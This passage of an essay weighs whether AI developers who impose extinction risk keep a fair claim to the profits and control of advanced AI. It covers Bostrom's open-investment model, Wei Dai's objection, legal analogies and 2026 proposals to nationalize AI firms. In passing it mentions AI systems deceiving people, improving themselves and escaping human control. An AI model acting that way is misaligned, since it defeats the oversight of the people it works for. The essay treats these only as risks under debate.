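The company can claim the whole benefit of superintelligence only in the first row, where it is also responsible for the whole danger. In the second row, it can answer the charge that it endangered her, but it has also done nothing for her. A developer who points to his rivals when people complain, and to his achievements when they discuss his profits, is relying on two different rows of the table.

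The third row is the most favorable to a company like Anthropic. Cutting the risk by two percentage points would prevent 160 million expected deaths, which is more good than almost anybody in history has done. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the company, and the company has a strong incentive to believe that it helped. The company would also deserve this credit for making AI safer, and profits are a poor measure of that, because customers pay for a useful product whether or not it reduced the chance of extinction.

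### Permission without the proceeds

Even if a developer convinced everyone with one of these defences, he would have shown only that he may go ahead, not who should keep the gains. Bostrom's paper leaves out the question of whether people who take part in a successful launch should get outsized "profits and glory".

Suppose a guardian manages an orphan's inheritance and puts some of it into risky shares because the child is likely to gain. If the shares rise in value, the profit belongs to the child. The guardian may deserve a fee for his work and a return on any money of his own that he invested. But he couldn't keep the child's profit as a reward for taking the risk, since he was allowed to take that risk only because the child stood to gain.

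Developers who rely on expected benefits are in a similar position, and their defence weakens as they keep more of those benefits for themselves. At a 20% risk, the woman with 40 years left comes out ahead only if a successful AI would give her more than 50 years (40 ÷ 0.8). If high prices meant that she got only 45, the highest risk worth taking would be about 11%, and the developers could no longer justify a 20% risk to her. The promise that everyone will benefit is part of their case for imposing the danger, so they can't treat sharing the benefits as generosity once the danger has passed.

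The rivals defence gives even less support to a developer's claim on the proceeds. If looters are emptying a museum, a passer-by may do the right thing by carrying off a painting because they would otherwise take it and probably damage it. The museum might owe him thanks and his expenses, but he can't keep the painting on the ground that somebody else would have stolen it.

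## Does imposing the risk weaken developers' claim to own and control advanced AI?

Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence leaves open who should own it. A year earlier, he had proposed letting investors worldwide buy into the companies that build advanced AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected that this would reward people for making human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied, and their short exchange is one of the few direct arguments about whether developers should lose part of their claim for endangering everyone.

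### Bostrom's case for open investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares ways to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In the open global investment model, companies build AGI, anyone in the world may buy their shares, and the government of the companies' home country sets safety rules. Bostrom thinks today's arrangements are already fairly close to this. The alternatives include a national programme like the Manhattan Project and international projects like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

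In Bostrom's fullest example, individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy shares in a single American company, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The US government promises not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it, and the company spreads its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. He hopes that powerful people who own shares will defend the arrangement, and that rival countries will feel less need to race if they can buy part of the project.

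Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than nationalization. A project owned by the American public would leave out about 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide, which is slightly less unequal. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more.

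This comparison assumes that people would own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. If a few thousand founders and early backers held about half the shares and everybody else held the rest in the usual proportions, the coefficient would be about 0.96 here too. Votes could be even more concentrated than profits. Bostrom gives an illustrative example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and suggests that the most powerful class might go to founders. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes.

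Everyone bears almost exactly the same risk, because everyone has one life to lose. Open investment may be less unequal than nationalization, but neither comes close to giving people ownership in proportion to the risk they bear.

### Wei Dai's objection

Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, where Dai commented that he had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round because he did not want to contribute to the risk of extinction. That round valued the company at $1 billion, and when Dai wrote the comment Anthropic was planning one at $170 billion. At that valuation, $1 million invested in the first round would have been worth about $170 million, before allowing for new shares issued in between.

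Dai objected that Bostrom's plan seemed to legitimize enormous wealth, or extra influence over the future, for founders and early investors who he thinks have made extinction more likely. He found this hard to accept because of its unfairness and the incentives it creates, and he thought Bostrom should have discussed it. Dai's own case illustrates the unfairness, since his caution cost him a fortune that an investor who ignored the danger would have made.

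Bostrom answered that financial rewards elsewhere in the economy have little connection with whether someone raises or lowers the risk of extinction, and he questioned whether AI calls for a different standard. Because people invested their time and money under the existing rules, he suggested a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He thought Dai's concern might be better reflected in how much moral praise they get, though he noted that prevailing norms seem to favour working on advanced AI. He added that governments could still tax the winners, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Only rates approaching 100% would be incompatible with his model.

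The point about confiscation is a good one for investments already made. But Dai was also worried about incentives, which affect what people do next. If a government announced today that companies taking certain dangerous steps would lose part of their future profits, a company that took those steps next year could hardly call the penalty retroactive.

The comparison with the rest of the economy is weaker. Rewards elsewhere have little to do with extinction risk because hardly any other business affects it much. When businesses cause more ordinary harm, such as poisoning a river, courts often make them pay. Dai could therefore say he is asking for the usual standard.

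The proposed tax is also mild. A founder who gained $1.5 trillion would pay the extra 10% on $500 billion, or $50 billion, about 3% of the total gain. The tax is also in tension with the promise, in Bostrom's fully developed model, that the host government will not impose "special punitive taxes" on the company. A general tax on enormous incomes might respect the wording of that promise, but if only the owners of one AI company had such incomes, they could reasonably call the tax special.

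Another commenter thought that liability for accidents might be enough, and cited a formula by Robin Hanson. The owner of an AI that caused harm would pay D = (M + H) × Fᴺ. H is the harm to the victims, lawmakers would choose M and F, and N is how many of eight aggravating conditions contributed, such as the AI improving itself or deceiving people. If H and M are both $1 million, F is 5 and three conditions apply, the owner pays $250 million ($2 million × 5³). Like Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages, this would work only if a smaller accident came first, so a developer who endangered everyone without causing an accident would keep all his gains.

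### Ann's bet

Ann has $10. She takes $10 from each of nine neighbours without asking, bets the whole $100 on a horse and wins $500. Does she owe the neighbours nothing, the $90 she took, or $450, which is nine-tenths of the winnings?

Hardly anyone would say Ann owes nothing. Giving back $90 would put the neighbours back where they were, but it would leave her with $410, when her own $10 accounts for only $50 of the winnings. She would have made $360 by gambling with other people's money, which would give her an incentive to do it again.

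Two arguments support giving the neighbours $450. The first is that every dollar bought an equal share of the winning ticket, so the neighbours own nine-tenths of it. The second is that if the neighbours had agreed to lend the money, they would have charged that much. Suppose the horse had a one-in-five chance of winning, so $500 was a fair prize for a $100 bet, and Ann could repay her neighbours only if it won. They would have wanted $50 back for every $10 they lent, because a one-in-five chance of $50 is worth $10.

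These arguments lead to different answers if the odds change. If the horse had an even chance, the neighbours could fairly have lent Ann the money in return for $20 on each $10, or $180 in all. But if they own nine-tenths of the ticket, Ann still owes them $450. The right answer therefore depends on whether the neighbours are more like part-owners or like lenders whom Ann forced to take a risk.

Britain's House of Lords faced a similar question in 2000, in *Foskett v McKeown*. A property developer had paid some of his life insurance premiums with about £20,000 that he held in trust for customers. He killed himself, and the insurer paid out £1 million. The judges voted three to two to give the customers at least £400,000 of the payout, in proportion to the share of the premiums their money had paid. The dissenting judges objected in part because the policy would have paid out even without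 the customers' money.

### Profiting from one's own wrong

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The grandfather's will left Palmer most of his property, but he might have changed it. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, so the majority relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge John Clinton Gray dissented, arguing that the criminal law had already set Palmer's punishment and that the court had no authority to add to it.

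Ronald Dworkin used the case to argue that judges apply principles as well as rules. He also pointed out that people often do profit from their wrongs. Someone who breaks an employment contract to take a better job may owe her old employer damages, but she keeps the new salary. A man who jumps bail and makes a brilliant investment in another state may go back to jail, but he keeps his profits.

Under the law of restitution, courts can sometimes make a deliberate wrongdoer hand over what he earned through the wrong, even if the victim lost nothing. In a 1936 Kentucky case, Edwards ran tours of a cave that he entered from his own land, although about a third of it lay under his neighbour's. The neighbour had no entrance and couldn't have used his part, but the court still awarded a third of the profits to the neighbour's estate. So a developer can't defend his profits just by saying that the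 risk he imposed didn't hurt anyone.

But endangering people's lives differs from taking their property. The neighbours' money bought most of Ann's ticket, and Edwards's customers paid to see a cave that was partly someone else's. People exposed to extinction contribute nothing to an AI company's product merely by being in danger, and the system would work just as well if half of them lived safely on another planet. They are more like people whose houses a gambler has secretly pledged to cover his losses. The homeowners don't own part of his ticket, but he would have had to pay a fee to anyone who agreed to guarantee his losses.

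Courts are also reluctant to take away profits from carelessness that hasn't hurt anyone. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by gamblers who said that a public lottery company's video machines were dangerously addictive. They sought the company's profits without trying to prove that the machines had harmed any of them, and the court held that negligence isn't a legal wrong until it causes damage. By that reasoning, a developer who negligently risked everyone's lives but harmed nobody could keep the proceeds. Criminal law is stricter, since reckless endangerment is a crime in many American states even if nobody gets hurt. People who think Smith's sleeper has a complaint against the man with the revolver will find the criminal law's approach more convincing.

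Palmer's case was easier than the developers' in two other ways. Nobody doubted that he had done wrong, and the court knew who should inherit instead, since his grandfather had two daughters. People disagree about whether developers may impose the risk from superintelligence, and if the owners of an AI company lost their claim to it, it would not be obvious who should own it instead.

### Five views of the claim

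Ann's bet shows that whether imposing the risk weakens a developer's claim depends heavily on the basis of that claim. The table covers the case where a developer has gambled with everyone's lives and the gamble has turned out well.

| What imposing the risk does to the claim | What Ann owes | What the developer may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, or $90 at most | All the profits |
| Reduces it by the expected harm | $450 if the horse had a one-in-five chance, $180 if it had an even chance | The profits minus a charge for the danger |
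| Destroys it | $490, everything except her own $10 | At most the money he put in |
| Makes it depend on a share and a say for those exposed | $450, and no more bets with their money unless they agree | What is left after others have had their share, with control subject to their say |
| Strengthens it, if he lowered the total risk | $450 minus a fee, if she saved the money from a worse gambler | The profits plus a reward for the added safety |

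Much of the case for leaving developers' claim intact comes from a commenter on Bostrom's post. AI products already help tens of millions of people, few people have the skill to build them, and a rising share price is the usual reward for investing in a useful service. Someone who holds this view can still support strict safety rules, since regulators can forbid the next dangerous step without taking anyone's property. Property would also be insecure if people could lose it whenever others judged their past work too risky.

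This view works when the danger does not contribute to the gain. A banker who speeds on her way to work keeps her salary, because she would have earned it at any speed. But if a haulage company beats its competitors because its drivers speed, part of its profit comes from the danger. Likewise, if an AI company wins by moving faster than is safe, part of its gain comes from the danger.

Reducing the claim by the expected harm would work well for the haulage company, and it would leave bakers with nearly all their profits because their vans pose so little danger. For AI, suppose a company has made $1 trillion and is charged $10 million for each expected death. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would cost the company $82 million, a tiny fraction of what it made, but a one-in-82,000 chance would cost it the full $1 trillion.

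The charge therefore depends almost entirely on an estimate of the danger that nobody can make reliably. If sceptics are right that the danger is close to zero, the owners might keep nearly everything, but on Hubinger's figure they would keep nothing.

The case for forfeiting the whole claim is that developers who keep part of it still profit from the risk they imposed. An embezzler who had to return only the stolen money would have a reason to try again. Dai's remarks about fairness lean in this direction, though he didn't propose confiscating anything. But forfeiture would treat a founder who thought the risk was 10% the same as an engineer who joined to work on safety or a teacher whose pension fund bought the shares. One commenter preferred to hold companies responsible, because even senior employees might have little freedom in how they do their jobs. Forfeiture would also remove a reason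 to be careful, since a company that had already lost its entire claim would have none left to lose by taking another risk.

Making the claim depend on both a share and a say addresses two complaints. A share addresses the complaint that others keep the gains from a danger everyone bore, which is also the idea behind the Risk Compensation Principle, and a say addresses the complaint that others made the decision. Open investment gives both to people with money, but it would do little for the girl in Azerbaijan. If her family managed to invest $100, she would own one ten-billionth of a trillion-dollar company. Someone would have to give her shares or hold them for her.

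The objection is that giving people a share of the gains and a say in later decisions can't make up for a gamble that has already happened. Ann can't justify having taken the money by promising afterwards to divide the winnings and ask next time. The people exposed to the risk would need a say before developers take a dangerous step. A share alone might do harm, because people who expect to gain may become too willing to accept the risk.

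The idea that lowering the total risk strengthens a developer's claim depends on the rivals defence. If his company made superintelligence safer than it would otherwise have been, he did everybody a service. The law of the sea rewards a similar service. Under a 1989 international convention, a person who voluntarily saves a ship in danger can claim a reward, and judges consider the risks he ran when setting the amount. But the reward can't exceed the value of what he saved, and he doesn't get to keep the ship. If his own misconduct made the rescue necessary, he can lose some or all of the reward. The people whose lives he saved owe him nothing under the convention, though he can claim part of the reward for any ship or cargo saved.

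An AI company that helped start a race and then made it somewhat safer would have trouble with the provision on misconduct. It would also have to show that it had made the race safer at all. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund Anthropic's first round, has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere, but he admits it is hard to know whether such efforts do more good than harm. A commenter who sided with Dai argued that early investors mattered more than Tallinn suggests, because their apparent endorsement helped Anthropic recruit the staff who made it valuable. He added that a large stake makes it costly for investors to criticize the company or support regulation that would hurt it.

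### What a $1 trillion prize does to a race

Dai's worry about incentives applies even to a developer who means no harm. Suppose the winner of the race to superintelligence will get $1 trillion, and a developer can skip some safety tests, which would add 5 percentage points to his chance of winning and 1 point to the chance of extinction. Skipping them is worth $50 billion to him on average (0.05 × $1 trillion) and adds 82 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8.2 billion). If he cares only about himself and values his own life at $1 billion, the added risk to his life offsets only $10 million of that gain.

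His only rival faces the same choice. If both skip the tests, neither has a better chance of winning than if both had run them, but the chance of extinction is about two percentage points higher, which means roughly 164 million more expected deaths. Still, each would have been worse off running the tests while the other skipped them.

Taxing the prize makes the temptation smaller but doesn't remove it. Even a 90% tax would leave the step worth $5 billion to the developer. Bostrom's extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion would make no difference in this example, because the prize doesn't exceed that threshold.

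A penalty for taking the dangerous step would work better. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of winning if he runs the tests and 25% if he skips them. His expected prize is $200 billion with the tests and $250 billion without them. If skipping the tests cost him more than a fifth of any winnings, he would do better to run them, since 25% of the remaining $800 billion is also $200 billion. This is a version of reducing the claim by the expected harm, but it doesn't require anyone to put a price on 82 million lives, because the penalty only has to exceed what the developer gains by taking the step.

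This would work only if someone outside the company found out that it had skipped the tests and was strong enough to collect the penalty from the winner. Independent evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei has called for, could help detect skipped tests. Collecting the penalty is harder, because a company with superintelligence might be more powerful than the government trying to fine it. Regulators would therefore do better to stop the step beforehand than to rely on the penalty.

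Bostrom recognizes that a company has less room for caution when rivals are close behind, and broad ownership might help. An investor with equal stakes in both companies gains nothing when one's chance of winning rises by 5 points at the other's expense, but she still bears the extra danger, so she would want both to run the tests. If open investment produced many shareholders like her, and they had the votes, it would weaken the race. But the founders' wealth would still depend mostly on their own companies, and if they held the shares with 1,000 votes each, she would have little influence.

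### Why control needs more than income

Even if developers may keep some of the profits, they need a further justification for controlling the technology. If they become very rich, other people may think it unfair, but most can carry on with their lives, and a later government can tax the developers. Developers who decide how to build and use superintelligence also decide what dangers everyone else will face. Other people can't escape those decisions, and after extinction or permanent disempowerment nobody could correct a mistake.

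People usually accept that owners control their businesses partly because others can protect themselves. Workers can quit, customers can go elsewhere and neighbours can sue. When those protections are too weak, the law limits the owner's control without necessarily taking the owner's income. Many ports, for example, require large ships to take on a local pilot to guide them through the harbour, even if the owner would rather not pay for one. The owner still keeps what customers paid to have the cargo carried.

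A developer who controls advanced AI would have power over the people he endangered to build it. Anyone who wants authority over others owes them a reason to accept it, and having risked their lives without disaster is a poor one. If anything, it is a reason to doubt his judgement about future risks. Suppose Häggström's taxi driver had ignored his passenger and jumped the gap safely. The passenger might still pay the fare, but wouldn't have to let him keep driving.

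A developer could say that changing managers in the middle of a race would be dangerous. Like Knight's case for concentrated management, this argument rests on competence, so the developer would have to give up control if someone more careful could take over.

In the comments on his post, Bostrom said his model offers a kind of double veto. The company can decline to build or release a system, and the host government can forbid it, so a dangerous step needs the agreement of both. This is an advantage over a national project like the Manhattan Project, which needs only the government's agreement and lets a few officials decide in secret. But the company and the government both expect to profit from going ahead, and they represent a small part of the people at risk. Bostrom also expects that if progress is fast enough, regulation won't keep up and much will depend on the values and competence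 of whoever holds the key positions. One critic objected that a system based on buying shares selects those people by wealth instead of wisdom.

Income and control are also hard to separate in practice. Someone with a trillion dollars can buy other companies and influence politicians. Someone can also have great power over an AI company without owning it. Sam Altman was running OpenAI in 2023 when he told the US Senate that he had no equity in it. A commenter on Bostrom's post suggested that the leaders of an AGI project should perhaps give up any chance of becoming worth more than a few million dollars, so that money wouldn't tempt them. But he added that richer people might then find it easier to control them.

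### From danger to public ownership

In 2026 some commentators argued that AI's dangers are a reason for the public to take it over. The American journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with, and cites Hubinger's estimate. *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that dangers including extinction make democratic control of advanced AI necessary. Adam Thierer had already objected, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage or even own the technology in the name of safety.

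Danger by itself is a reason to stop or restrict an activity, whoever owns it. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that in December Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, warned that AI could escape human control. He proposed to ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place. One would expect such a proposal from an argument about danger, and it doesn't require the government to own anything.

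Sanders does want public ownership, but mainly because of how AI companies built their systems. In June, he mentioned the fear of catastrophe in *Public should own half of big AI companies*, but he based his proposal on the claim that the companies had used humanity's books, art, code and research without permission or payment. He called for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would give the government votes and seats on their boards.

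This argument is closer to Ann's bet than the argument from danger is, because something that belonged to the neighbours did go into the winning ticket. The libertarian magazine Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership", and that living in a world full of past inventions gives Sanders no veto over what Anthropic does. The first point has some force. A novelist who has read a thousand novels doesn't owe their authors half of her royalties, though she may owe something if she copied them. But the veto doesn't have to come from ownership, since a woman who lives next to a chemical plant can demand that it stop poisoning her even if she owns no shares in it.

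To get from the danger to public ownership, a commentator would need four more claims:

1. Someone should go on building advanced AI despite the danger.
2. Regulators could not make private owners build it safely enough.
3. A government would build it more safely.
4. That government would act for the people exposed to the danger.

Anyone who wants superintelligence banned rejects the first claim, at least for superintelligence. Nuclear power is a reason to doubt the second, because private companies own most American reactors, yet a public regulator can refuse them a licence or order their reactors to shut down. Someone could answer that AI moves too fast for this kind of regulation, or that its owners will soon be too powerful to regulate. Those are serious arguments, but they depend on facts about AI companies and governments, not only on the danger of AI.

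The record on the third claim is mixed. The Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and the American government ran the Trinity test. But public owners would see the race differently. If Americans held half of the $1 trillion prize through a public fund, skipping the safety tests would be worth $25 billion to them on average, or about $74 each. Each would also face an extra 1% risk of death, which is a loss of $100,000 at $10 million per life. A founder might still take that bet, but ordinary citizens who understood it would have good reason to refuse. The officials in charge of the fund might not think like ordinary citizens, especially if they were worried about China.

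The fourth claim is hardest to defend outside the United States. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an independent commission would use the proposed fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the American people. Divided among Americans, $7 trillion is about $20,600 each, enough to compensate them for a roughly one in 490 risk of death. That risk is about half the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. The girl in Azerbaijan would bear the same risk from AI as Americans but get no money and no vote, though she would benefit if the commission stopped something that endangered everyone.

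Some proposals would give the public income without control. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a podcast on which technology enthusiasts rejected Sanders's 50% but were open to a government stake of 5–10% as a condition of doing business in the United States. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments could hold small, non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public support, and thinks this would also make the companies look more legitimate. Such a stake might be a fair return on public money, but it would be close to useless as a response to the danger, because the public would gain whenever the company won a race that the public had no power to slow down.
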